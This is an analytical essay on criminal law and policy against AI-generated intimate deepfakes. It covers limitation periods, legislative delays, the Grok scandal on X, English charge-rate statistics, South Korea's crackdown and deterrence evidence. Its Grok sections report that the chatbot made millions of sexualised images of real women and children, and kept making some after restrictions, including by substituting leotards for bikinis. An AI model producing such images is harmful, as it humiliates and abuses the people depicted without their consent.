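This particularly affects the images from the Grok outcry. Suppose a user had Grok make and post a picture of a woman on 5 January 2026. The creation offence did not exist until 6 February, so it cannot apply. The six-month time limit for the basic sharing offence ran out in early July. Unless the extension in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force before then, police still waiting for account data in the autumn could proceed only by proving one of the purposes that the basic offence was meant not to require.

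A prosecution for the creation offence must begin within six months of prosecutors having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. If a man makes a deepfake on 10 March 2026 and prosecutors have enough evidence on 10 January 2029, the six-month limit would give them until July, but the three-year limit expires in March. Any time spent examining his phone before there is enough evidence counts only towards the three years. The prosecutor also has to show that he made the picture after the offence came into force, and the file's date may not prove this because copying the file to a new phone can change it.

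### How the elements combine

Suppose an offence has five elements: the defendant did the act, he did it intentionally, the picture is fake, it shows a real woman, and she did not consent. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the prosecutor has a 0.9 chance of proving each element. If the elements are independent, the chance of proving all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. If the legislature adds a purpose element that the prosecutor has a 0.6 chance of proving, the chance of proving every element falls to about 0.35.

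The elements of an offence are not independent in practice, because the same evidence often proves several. A seized phone may hold a woman's photograph, the instruction typed into the AI tool, the finished picture and a message about why the user made it. All the elements therefore look stronger when police have the phone than when they don't.

Suppose police get the phone in 80 per cent of cases. The chances in the table below are set so that each element still averages 0.9 and purpose still averages 0.6. The elements are independent within each column.

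| | With the phone | Without it | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five elements | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Purpose | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All five elements | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| All five and purpose | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The overall chances are 0.74 without a purpose element and 0.51 with one, both well above the figures for independent elements. Actual conviction rates would differ from these figures too, because prosecutors drop weak cases, many defendants plead guilty, and most of those who go to trial dispute one or two elements and concede the rest. Judges also tell jurors to consider whether they are sure of each element, not to multiply probabilities.

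In this example, removing the purpose element raises the chance of conviction from 0.63 to 0.90 when police have the phone, but only from 0.01 to 0.07 when they do not. A per se offence therefore helps most when investigators already know who the man is and have his device. It would make very little difference to a woman whose picture came from an anonymous account that the police cannot trace.

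## Keeping offences in step with new AI capabilities

Even with good evidence, a prosecutor cannot secure a conviction for conduct that was not a crime when the defendant did it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its account of AI-made nudes in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens with the faces of female celebrities. English law had no specific offence against such pictures for another six years.

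### Three delays

Legislators have to recognise a problem, pass a law about it and bring that law into force. The table shows how many months each step took, starting in December 2017. Recognition here means the first formal proposal, made by the government in England or by senators in the United States.

| Offence | Recognising the problem | Passing the law | Bringing it into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
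| English sharing offence | 59 months, to November 2022 | 11, to October 2023 | 3, to January 2024 | 73 |
| US federal offence | 78 months, to June 2024 | 11, to May 2025 | 0 | 89 |
| English creation offence | 76 months, to April 2024 | 14, to June 2025 | 8, to February 2026 | 98 |
| English tool offence | 96 months, to December 2025 | 6 for both steps, to June 2026 | | 102 |

The first step took at least three-quarters of the time in every row, but it involved more than "recognising" the problem. British ministers asked the Law Commission to review the field in 2019, and the Commission then advised against a creation offence. Disagreement about whether private creation should be a crime therefore took up much of the 76 months. The starting date also makes the tool offence look slower than it was, because DeepNude, the first well-known nudification app, appeared only in 2019.

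A legislature that already has a suitable offence can move much faster. Virginia extended its revenge porn law to falsely created images from July 2019, 19 months after the Reddit pictures. It kept the existing requirements of malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, which probably gave legislators less to debate.

The last delay is the easiest to shorten. A minister signed the regulations to start the English creation offence 210 days after royal assent, and the offence took effect three weeks later. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said in the written answer *Intimate Image Abuse* that the government needed time to manage the effects on the criminal justice system, and that 21 days' notice is standard for new offences. Critics thought the government was being needlessly slow, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

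### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could post a photograph, ask Grok to alter it, and get the result as a public reply. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests for Grok to undress women and children in images rose sharply.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, which is more than 8,000 an hour. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums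 for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated the total at about three million sexualised images. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images and judged 65 per cent of them sexualised, including 101 of children. That implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children overall, but because the sample contained only 101, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

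The two totals differ partly because the Center also counted men and children. Its definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear, and neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented. Both are good evidence of scale, but they don't reliably show how many crimes users committed.

#### Which laws applied

In England, sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime. The offence covers making an image available "by any means", so a user who asked Grok for one in a public thread, knowing the reply would be public, could have committed it even though Grok posted the image. Making sexual images of adults was still legal, as STV News' *UK to tighten laws on AI-produced sexual deepfakes amid Grok backlash* pointed out, so a user who made the same picture privately in Grok's app committed no offence. Sexual images of children were illegal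 both to make and to share.

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs on 12 January that the content on X "is illegal" (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). She described pictures of women in bikinis, tied up and gagged, bruised or covered in blood. Some of these would count as sexual, but an edit that only put a woman in a bikini was probably lawful, since people often wear bikinis in public.

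American federal law was narrower still. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers nudity and sexual acts but not most bikini pictures, and platforms did not have to remove reported images until May. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention, although California's attorney general opened an investigation.

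Some of the fastest responses relied on older and broader laws. French ministers reported the content to prosecutors on 2 January as "manifestly illegal", according to BOOM's *Grok Faces Global Backlash as Countries Clamp Down on Non-Consensual AI Images*. On the same day, India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images. Indonesia cited its anti-pornography laws when it blocked Grok, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the chatbot, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026), and the Philippines followed within days. A general ban on pornography lets a country act without a deepfake law, but it also restricts images that consenting adults make of themselves.

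X's restrictions partly followed these legal differences. On 8 January it limited image creation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where this was illegal, as Communicate reported. A ban can therefore affect what a company's software does even if nobody is prosecuted.

However, the restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users of its app and website could still make sexual images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) shows that explicit material was still on the platform in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*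 (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it that the people shown had not consented.

#### How the scandal started a dormant offence

Parliament had passed the creation offence six months before the images began to spread, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. A member of the House of Lords asked about the delay on 5 January, and a week later Kendall promised to bring the offence into force "this week". The Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) were signed that week, on 15 January, but set the start date as 6 February, four weeks after the nine-day surge ended.

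The Grok scandal had less influence on the tool offence, though it added urgency to an existing plan. The government had already announced a ban on nudification apps on 18 December 2025, as a Home Office minister noted in another written answer headed *Intimate Image Abuse*.

### Wording that covers new techniques

In 1994 Parliament added the term "pseudo-photograph" to the *Protection of Children Act 1978*. Home computers had made it easy to paste a child's face onto an adult's body, and the old law covered only photographs. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". This definition was written before AI image generators existed, but it covered Grok's realistic images of children in 2025 without amendment.

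Technology-neutral wording describes the act or its result rather than the technique, but it still has limits. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that two photographs taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because the result did not look like one photograph. Parliament had to create a separate offence in 2009 for cartoons and other unrealistic images of child abuse. The sharing offence for adults also uses technology-neutral wording, "appear to show", as a lawyer noted in IT Brief UK's *Kendall urges X to curb Grok's AI sexual deepfakes* (2026).

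A definition based on a technique becomes outdated much faster. If a legislature had responded to the Reddit pictures by banning face swapping, the ban would not have covered DeepNude in 2019, which kept the original face and generated a fake body. Italy's offence has the opposite problem, because it requires the use of AI and so does not cover older tools.

Definitions of services can become outdated in the same way. The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates services that let users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time may be none of these. In February, when the Act was just over two years old, Ofcom (2026), which enforces it, said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it could investigate X.

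American states are inconsistent about which technology companies their laws cover. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target companies or tools. Several states punish "creating" an image without making clear who counts as the creator when one company trains a model, another builds an app on it and a customer types the request. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of a tool that was used to make a deepfake, while Tennessee's ban on child-abuse tools depends on what the tool was designed for. A tool built for abuse but never used might therefore escape the Arkansas law.

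#### Audio, text and partial edits

Wording an offence to cover any technique does not help when the output is new. The English intimate-image offences cover only pictures and films, so a man who clones a colleague's voice to make a recording in which she seems to be having sex commits none of them. They also do not cover an explicit story that a chatbot writes about her. Realism tests exclude some pictures too, such as a cartoon that everyone recognises as her.

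Partial edits are probably the most common problem. A program can leave a woman clothed but make the clothes tighter, change her pose or add bruises. Grok's switch from bikinis to leotards shows how easily users can get a slightly different picture that causes much the same humiliation. Future smart glasses might show the wearer a live "undressed" view of people in the street without saving anything, and a court would then have to decide whether the wearer had created an image.

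The better approach to these gaps is to define specifically what the material must show, however it is made, and to add audio or another new form when there is evidence of abuse. Banning any sexual representation of a person without consent would close all the gaps, but it would also cover private diaries and pencil drawings. In the United States, it would invite the overbreadth challenges that narrower laws have survived.

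### Letting ministers update an offence

Drug law offers a model for updating offences quickly. British ministers can add a substance to the list of controlled drugs by order, with Parliament's approval. Since 2011 they have also been able to ban the supply of a new drug for up to a year while experts study it. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Touby v. United States* (1991) because Congress had set limits on how the government could use it. A deepfake statute could let ministers extend its definition of "image" to cover sexual audio.

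This saves time but weakens democratic control. Members of Parliament can accept or reject an order of this kind but usually cannot amend it, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. A minister who can redefine a crime can also widen it for political reasons. Drug lists name particular chemicals, whereas a power to add new kinds of "harmful synthetic content" could extend to satire. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting ministers add forms of material but not create new prohibited acts or raise penalties, and by making each addition lapse unless legislators confirm it.

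Another drawback is delay. Parliament let ministers choose when the creation offence would start, and they did not bring it into force until months after Parliament had approved it.

Review clauses preserve more control but do less to keep the law current. The review of the reasonable-excuse defence due by February 2028, for example, need not lead to any change. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, puts more pressure on legislators to act. Abbas and colleagues found that sunset clauses and mandatory reviews were uncommon in laws on online misinformation outside emergency COVID-19 measures. A sunset clause suits an experimental rule about elections better than a ban on intimate deepfakes, because making the deepfakes would become legal again if Parliament ran out of time to renew the ban.

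### Whether harm-based crimes age

Supporters of harm-based offences sometimes argue that these offences never need updating, because causing loss or fear is wrong whatever tool the offender uses. Blackmail law supports this, since a 1968 statute already covers a threat to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays.

A crime that requires a familiar kind of loss can still become outdated because of how it describes the method. Until the *Fraud Act 2006*, the English deception offences generally required the offender to deceive a human being, so someone who entered false details into a machine might not have committed one. Without the 2006 Act's rule on machines, playing a cloned voice to a bank's automated identity check could have fallen outside these offences for the same reason.

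New kinds of injury are harder to fit within existing offences. The *Offences against the Person Act 1861* punishes "actual bodily harm", and its drafters were thinking of physical wounds. In *R v Ireland* (1997), a case about a man who terrified women with silent phone calls, the House of Lords held that the phrase could include psychiatric illness. But the courts have not extended it to distress that falls short of a recognised illness. A woman who is humiliated by a deepfake and sleeps badly for months, but has no diagnosable condition, has not suffered "actual bodily harm".

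Some harms are spread across many victims and offenders. Ding and colleagues describe women withdrawing from online spaces for fear of abuse, and schools in Australia and South Korea letting pupils remove their pictures from yearbooks. A pupil who does this loses something even if nobody ever makes a deepfake of her. No prosecutor could prove that a particular defendant caused that loss, so an offence that requires proof of harm is unlikely to cover it. A ban on making deepfakes at least addresses the conduct that people fear.

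### Conduct before the law starts

Parliament could not simply have backdated the creation offence to catch Grok's users. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone of an act that was not a crime when they did it, and the US Constitution also bars retroactive criminal laws. People need to be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. The rule also stops a government from criminalising what its opponents have already done.

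Courts may still develop an existing offence gradually. In *SW v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a man's conviction for raping his wife, although English law had traditionally exempted husbands. Judges had been narrowing the exemption for years, so he could have foreseen that it would not protect him. A court could reason similarly that an old definition of "photograph" includes a new file format. It could not use that reasoning to punish someone for privately creating an image when no offence yet covered creation.

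Suppose a man made a fake nude of his colleague in Grok's app on 20 January 2026. Kendall had already told MPs that people who create such images "are committing a criminal offence", but a minister's statement does not change the law, and the man can never be guilty of the creation offence for that picture. Merely keeping it is still not a crime. If he sends it to a friend in March, he can be guilty of sharing it, because sharing is a new act.

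Similar reasoning applies to tools. A developer who finished a nudification app in 2025 did not commit the tool offence by building it, but commits it by offering the app to customers after 29 June 2026. A possession offence would go further, because someone who keeps an old file still possesses it after the law starts. A legislature creating such an offence could give people a few weeks to delete their files.

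Regulators may be able to act when prosecutors cannot. X's duties to deal with illegal content under the *Online Safety Act 2023* began in March 2025, so Ofcom can penalise X for what happened in January 2026 without applying any law retrospectively.

### The case against hurrying

The main objection to new offences after a scandal is that officials have often not used the laws they already have. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, makes this argument about Europe. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that adding a ban on nudification tools is better than vigorously enforcing the existing duties.

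British experience partly supports this argument. Kendall said in January that Ofcom's investigation must not take "months and months". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in mid-October, nine months after opening the case, the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not found that X broke the law. Another criminal offence would not have sped this up. But enforcement could not have covered every case, because Ofcom had no power over images that people made privately in the standalone app.

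Haste can also produce bad law. After a series of dog attacks in 1991, Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act within weeks. Courts then struggled to decide which dogs belonged to the banned types, and in 1997 Parliament had to relax the rules on destroying them. California's ban on election deepfakes, AB 2839, took effect as soon as the governor signed it in September 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later. Adding offences one at a time can also leave them mismatched, like Florida's offences for generating and promoting sexual deepfakes.

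These examples show the risk of hurried drafting, but the English creation offence was not drafted in a hurry. Ministers, peers and academics had argued about its wording for more than a year before it passed, and the scandal changed only its starting date. Vergnolle's criticism applies more strongly to the EU's ban, because legislators added it to a bill already under way and left regulators to decide later what counts as an adequate safeguard.

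## Measuring whether a new offence brings more charges or less abuse

Vergnolle argues that officials often leave existing laws unused. If so, a legislature needs a way to find out whether a new offence does any better. The usual measure is the charge rate, the share of police-recorded offences that end in a charge or summons. England and Wales come closest to a before-and-after test, because on 31 January 2024 the basic offence of sharing an intimate image stopped requiring an intention to cause distress. The charge rate was lower after that date than two years before it.

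### Police figures before and after the English reform

The domestic abuse charity Refuge asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales how many intimate image offences they had recorded between July 2021 and February 2026, and how the cases ended. Jones reports in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* that 27 forces replied and 25 gave outcomes. Those 25 recorded 21,905 offences, of which 1,047 (4.8 per cent) led to a charge or summons. They do not include West Midlands Police or London's Metropolitan Police, two of the largest forces.

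| | July 2021 to June 2022 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offences | 4,058 | 5,151 |
| Charges or summonses | 236 | 233 |
| Charge rate | 5.8% | 4.5% |

The number of charges hardly changed. The charge rate fell because police recorded more offences, and almost all of the increase came in the year to June 2025, the first full year under the new law. Recorded offences rose by 25.8 per cent that year, which implies a total of about 4,100 the year before, close to the 2021/22 total.

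The reform itself probably produced some of this increase. A man who sent his ex-girlfriend's picture to his football team to show off had not committed the old offence, so police had no such crime to record, but now they do. If they record cases like his but charge only the same people as before, the charge rate falls.

Recording practice also changed. Forces did not have to record threats to share images consistently until the day the reform began. In the 11 forces that could count them, recorded threats rose by 344 per cent between 2021/22 and 2024/25. The Office for National Statistics attributes about 13,000 of the sexual offences police recorded in the year to March 2025 to two new categories, sharing or threatening to share intimate images and sending pictures of genitals. It warns that the increase may not mean more crime. More victims may also have come forward.

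Unfinished cases make the charge rate look lower in recent years, because older cases have had longer to reach a charge. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that, of all sexual offences recorded in the year to March 2025, 4.2 per cent had led to a charge when the figures were first published and 7.4 per cent a year later. Unfinished cases may explain less of the fall in the charge rate for intimate image cases, which seem to close faster. In the West Midlands, only 10 of the 904 intimate image cases recorded in the year to June 2025 were still open when the force answered a request for figures in 2026.

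A general decline in charging cannot explain the fall either. Home Office figures show that the charge rate for all crimes with a victim rose from 4.6 per cent in the year to March 2022 to 6.3 per cent three years later. This is only slight evidence against the reform, because the total includes crimes such as shoplifting, which shop cameras often record.

These figures neither prove that the reform failed nor support a claim that it raised charging. The new law took effect across England and Wales on the same day, so no police force remained under the old law for comparison.

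The differences between forces are much larger than the change over time. Cheshire Police charged 10.4 per cent of the intimate image offences they recorded (94 of 907), while neighbouring Staffordshire charged 2.9 per cent (28 of 966). Both forces applied the same law, and both included threats in their figures. Some of the gap may come from how they record crimes, but local practice probably matters at least as much as the wording of the statute.

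#### What the 56 per cent refers to

Refuge's research found that police closed the case in 12,265 of all 21,905 offences, or 56 per cent, despite having a named suspect, because the victim did not support action or the evidence was too weak. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) misreports this figure, one of the research's most quoted, by stating that nobody faced a charge in 56 per cent of cases where police had identified a suspect.

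The share is far higher among cases with an identified suspect. Adding the 1,047 charges to those 12,265 cases gives 13,312, of which about 92 per cent ended without a charge. Cautions and other less common outcomes would change that figure only a little. The confusion may have arisen because a second percentage is almost the same. Of the 12,265 cases, 6,848 (55.8 per cent) ended because the victim did not support further action. In the other 5,417, the victim supported it, but police or prosecutors found the evidence too weak.

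Refuge (2026) also describes the 1,047 as "perpetrators" in its press release. The forces counted offences, and one man can commit several.

#### How many cases involve deepfakes

In January 2026 a Home Office minister said in a written answer headed *Intimate Image Abuse* that the government does not hold central figures on how many of the 21,905 offences involved a deepfake. The number of reported deepfakes is probably small. In *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, Mortimer counts 63 reports of people sharing synthetic sexual images in a year when 4,390 people contacted the helpline directly. Mortimer thinks the real number of synthetic images is much higher, because victims often do not know the images exist. The English figures are therefore mainly evidence about real photographs, for which victims more often know what happened and who did it.

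### Whether the base offence is easier to charge

If having to prove purpose is a real obstacle to charging the more serious sharing offences, charges should be more frequent for the base offence, which doesn't require that proof. West Midlands Police, whose figures are separate from those of the 25 forces, released outcomes for each kind of offence. The table covers cases recorded from the start of the new law to the end of February 2026 and omits some less common outcomes.

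| Outcome | Sharing without consent | Sharing to distress or for gratification | Threatening to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded offences | 199 | 1,254 | 514 |
| Charge or summons | 8 (4.0%) | 26 (2.1%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Suspect named, victim did not support action | 75 (38%) | 476 (38%) | 220 (43%) |
| Suspect named, victim supportive, evidence too weak | 45 (23%) | 264 (21%) | 82 (16%) |
| Investigation complete, no suspect found | 23 (12%) | 228 (18%) | 111 (22%) |
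| Still open | 16 (8%) | 70 (6%) | 29 (6%) |

The base offence has nearly twice the charge rate, but that rate is based on only eight charges. If police were equally likely to charge both kinds of sharing offence, we would expect about five charges from 199 base offences, with roughly a one in twelve chance of eight or more. In the first year of the new law, the base offence had the lower charge rate. Among cases with adult victims, West Midlands Police charged none of 51 base offences and 5 of 495 purpose-based ones, although they had made 12 arrests for the base offence.

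The two groups also contain different cases. Police choose a category when they record the crime, and presumably use the base offence when they see no sign of a purpose. A case can change category later. In the year to March 2026, about one in eight charges for crimes with a victim was for a different offence from the one police first recorded. Police recorded about 86 per cent of the West Midlands sharing cases as purpose-based. If they categorised those cases correctly, relatively few victims needed the wider base offence, though some officers may have picked the more serious category regardless.

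The base offence could also help by letting juries convict when they doubt the alleged purpose. That benefit would appear in verdicts, not in charge figures.

Police dropped 38 per cent of each kind of sharing case for lack of victim support, so the table gives no sign that a consent-based offence keeps more victims involved, even though a trial for it need not examine the offender's aims. Jones reports that some women meet officers who blame them for having shared the pictures or worry about how many officers will look at the images, and that some fear retaliation. Changing the elements of an offence does not address these problems. Jones's accounts come from Refuge's own clients, who may have had worse experiences than most, but 244 of the 320 helpline clients who said they had gone to the police also described a negative experience.

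The best like-for-like comparison in the West Midlands combines sharing and threats, because the old offence covered both. In 2022/23 the force recorded 823 offences under the old law and charged 20. In 2024/25 it recorded 904 under the three new categories and again charged 20.

#### Who decides that the evidence is too weak

Police close most weak cases before they reach a prosecutor. Cleveland Police (2025) published outcomes for intimate image offences recorded between January 2024 and the start of June 2025. Where the victim was supportive, police closed 34 cases for lack of evidence and prosecutors closed one. The equivalent figures from Greater Manchester Police (2025), which also include voyeurism, were 276 and 16. An officer who wrongly believes that the offence still requires proof of malice can close a case for that reason, so training may raise the charge rate more than another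 amendment would.

Fewer figures are available from prosecutors. In the first year of the 2015 revenge porn law, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecuted 206 people, according to Refinery29 (2016). For later years, the CPS's *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024* gives convictions in one force area. Staff read individual files and counted 9 convictions in 2021, 11 in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 12 in the first half of 2024. Judges imposed custodial sentences in 36 of the 47.

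Many of the defendants behind the apparent acceleration in 2024 had probably shared the images before the reform, in which case the old law still applied to them. The CPS had also destroyed 27 other files from the period, enough to change the trend completely.

Court orders depriving offenders of property such as phones did rise clearly, from 3 in all of 2023 to 17 in the first nine months of 2024, according to a Ministry of Justice answer headed *Intimate Image Abuse*. The numbers are small, but taking the device from the offender may matter more to a victim than the length of the sentence, because the device can hold the only copy of the picture.

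### South Korea's crackdown and its new law

South Korea changed its law and its policing within weeks of each other. On 28 August 2024, after the scandal over Telegram groups, police began a crackdown. The amended law took effect in mid-October and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing deepfakes from five to seven years.

Police figures make it possible to separate the two. The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes* reports 921 cases between January and 14 October 2024, 476 of them after the crackdown began. Asia Economy's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives 649 cases for January to November, but its daily average of 6.98 is correct only if those cases all came from the 93 days of the crackdown up to late November. On that reading, the rates were as follows.

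| Period | Reported deepfake cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024, before the crackdown | 445 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 14 October 2024, crackdown under the old law | 476 | 9.9 |
| 15 October to 28 November 2024, crackdown under the new law | 173 | 3.8 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 |

Reports rose fivefold before the new law applied, so the scandal and the police campaign must have caused the jump. Reports peaked at an average of 17.57 a day, then fell. Police said arrests had slowed the crime, according to Asia Economy's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Arrests may have had that effect, but reports would also have fallen as the news coverage faded and people finished reporting old images.

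Arrests are harder to follow over time. Lee's *Deepfake and Acquaintance Abuse Punishments Surge... Half Are Teenagers* reports that police caught 248 people from June 2020 to November 2021, the first year and a half of the original deepfake offence. They caught 573 in the first 11 months of 2024. Of those 573, 94 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment, so an arrest total overstates how many people a law can punish.

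For the year from November 2024, police reported 3,557 suspects across every kind of online sex crime. Solved cases of these crimes rose by half on the year before, from 2,273 to 3,411, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The Korea Herald puts the number of reported cases at 4,413, so police solved about 77 per cent. This rate is not comparable with England's 4.8 per cent, because a Korean case counts as solved when police identify a suspect. By the Korean test, the English forces solved about 61 per cent of their cases.

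The number of deepfake sex videos sent to South Korea's media regulator for review gives some idea of how much material is in circulation. The regulator received 7,187 in 2023 and 23,109 in 2024. The number fell to 15,808 in 2025, the first full year of the new law, but the 2026 count had already reached 17,378 by August, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). An assessment at the end of 2025 could have credited the law with a fall of almost a third. The number of videos sent for review also depends on how hard people look for them, so neither the fall nor the rise is a clean measure of abuse.

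*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) suggests two reasons why heavy penalties may deter less than legislators hoped. A police team leader said many young suspects did not realise they had committed a serious offence, and a penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't know about it. Foreign platforms also answered only 58 per cent of 26,697 police requests for data, so offenders who use those platforms have a fair chance of staying anonymous.

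### What drink-driving laws show about deterrence

The best evidence on whether a per se offence deters the conduct it bans comes from drink-driving, because officials count road deaths whether or not police catch the driver. Before October 1967, a British prosecutor had to prove that alcohol had impaired a motorist's ability to drive properly. The *Road Safety Act 1967* made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and let police use roadside breath tests to enforce the limit.

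In *Determining the Social Effects of a Legal Reform* (1970), Ross, Campbell and Glass compared casualties on weekend nights with casualties at hours when the pubs were closed. Weekend-night casualties dropped abruptly when the law began, while casualties during closed hours barely changed. A general improvement in cars or roads would have affected both, so this is strong evidence that the law worked. In the law's first year, Britain had about 1,150 fewer road deaths, a fall of roughly 15 per cent. The share of drivers killed who were over the limit fell from about 25 to about 15 per cent.

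The effect did not last, and by the mid-1970s the share of dead drivers who were over the limit was higher than before the Act. H. Laurence Ross argued in *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973) that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught, and that they gradually learned how few tests the police did. Ross later studied Cheshire, where police greatly increased breath testing for short periods in 1975 with no change in the law, and found that casualties fell again.

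American research concerns a smaller change, because most states already had a per se limit of 0.10 per cent and lowered it to 0.08. Hingson, Heeren and Winter (1996), in *Lowering State Legal Blood Alcohol Limits to 0.08%*, paired each of the first five states to do so with a neighbour that had not. The share of fatal crashes in which a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 per cent died fell by 16 per cent more in the states that lowered the limit. Critics objected to the choice of neighbours, and some of the five states had begun to suspend drunk drivers' licences more quickly at about the same time.

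Later estimates are lower. Shults and colleagues reviewed nine studies in 2001 and found a median fall of 7 per cent in alcohol-related deaths. *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities* (Freeman 2007) used data from more years and states and found no measurable effect. A 2002 review by Elder and colleagues found that police checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by about a fifth, so visible enforcement seems to reduce harm at least as much as the exact limit does.

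These studies are only a loose guide to deepfake law. The British Act introduced the fixed limit together with breath tests and a publicity campaign, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from removing the need to prove impairment. Police can also stop drivers when and where people drink, and a motorist who sees a checkpoint learns that the risk of being caught is real. Someone making a fake nude at home sees no checkpoints, so his sense of the risk will come from news reports and warnings in the software. If few prosecutions follow, it may fade as drivers' fear of the breath test did.

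A ban on private deepfakes might still deter some people whom the police could never catch, because many people obey a clear law without considering their chances of being caught. British attitudes to drink-driving hardened over several decades, which gives this some support. But police kept testing drivers and there were repeated campaigns during that time, so the change is poor evidence of what a statute can do alone.

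### A civil penalty and a prison sentence for the same man

Australia used both civil and criminal law against Antonio Rotondo, who made fake nudes of women and girls, including pupils at a Brisbane school, and emailed some of the images to the school. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports the outcomes. A judge fined Rotondo A$25,000 for contempt after he ignored a court order to stop publishing. In late 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 in a civil case brought by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. A jury later convicted him of 17 offences, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. He had already served that time while awaiting trial, and he stayed in custody on other charges.

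The civil case was closer to a per se rule. The regulator had to prove on the balance of probabilities that he posted intimate images without consent, but did not have to prove distress or malice. In the criminal case, the jury convicted him of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. Much of that case depended on harm, because Queensland's image offence applies only if the distribution would reasonably cause the person distress. The convictions are not surprising, given that he sent fake nudes of pupils to their own school.

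The civil route was faster, but not by much. Police arrested Rotondo in October 2023, and the civil penalty came about two years later and the criminal sentence almost three. The contempt fine came within months, but only because he had defied an existing order. A regulator can ask for such an order while the images are still spreading, which may help victims more than the eventual penalty.

Neither route would have worked well if Rotondo had stayed abroad. He committed the offences while living in the Philippines, and police arrested him after he travelled to Queensland. A large civil penalty also has little effect on someone who cannot pay it. Rotondo told police that "you cannot stop deepfakes" and that making them was fun, which suggests that neither route would probably have deterred him. Prison at least kept him away from his victims for a time.

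### The data a legislature should require

A legislature could settle several of these disputes cheaply by writing reporting duties into the statute. The table lists the most useful data and what England and Wales have now.

| Question | Data needed | Present position in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Does the base offence bring extra charges and convictions? | Outcomes for each exact offence, following every case for at least two years | Court statistics separate the base offence; police figures depend on individual requests |
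| Does the law reach deepfakes? | A marker on each record showing whether the image is synthetic | No central record |
| Where do cases fail? | The reason for closing each case, and whether police or prosecutors closed it | Some forces can provide this |
| Whom does the law punish? | Offenders' ages, sentences and device seizures | Partial |
| Is there less abuse? | Repeated surveys and independent counts of images and tool use | No regular measure |

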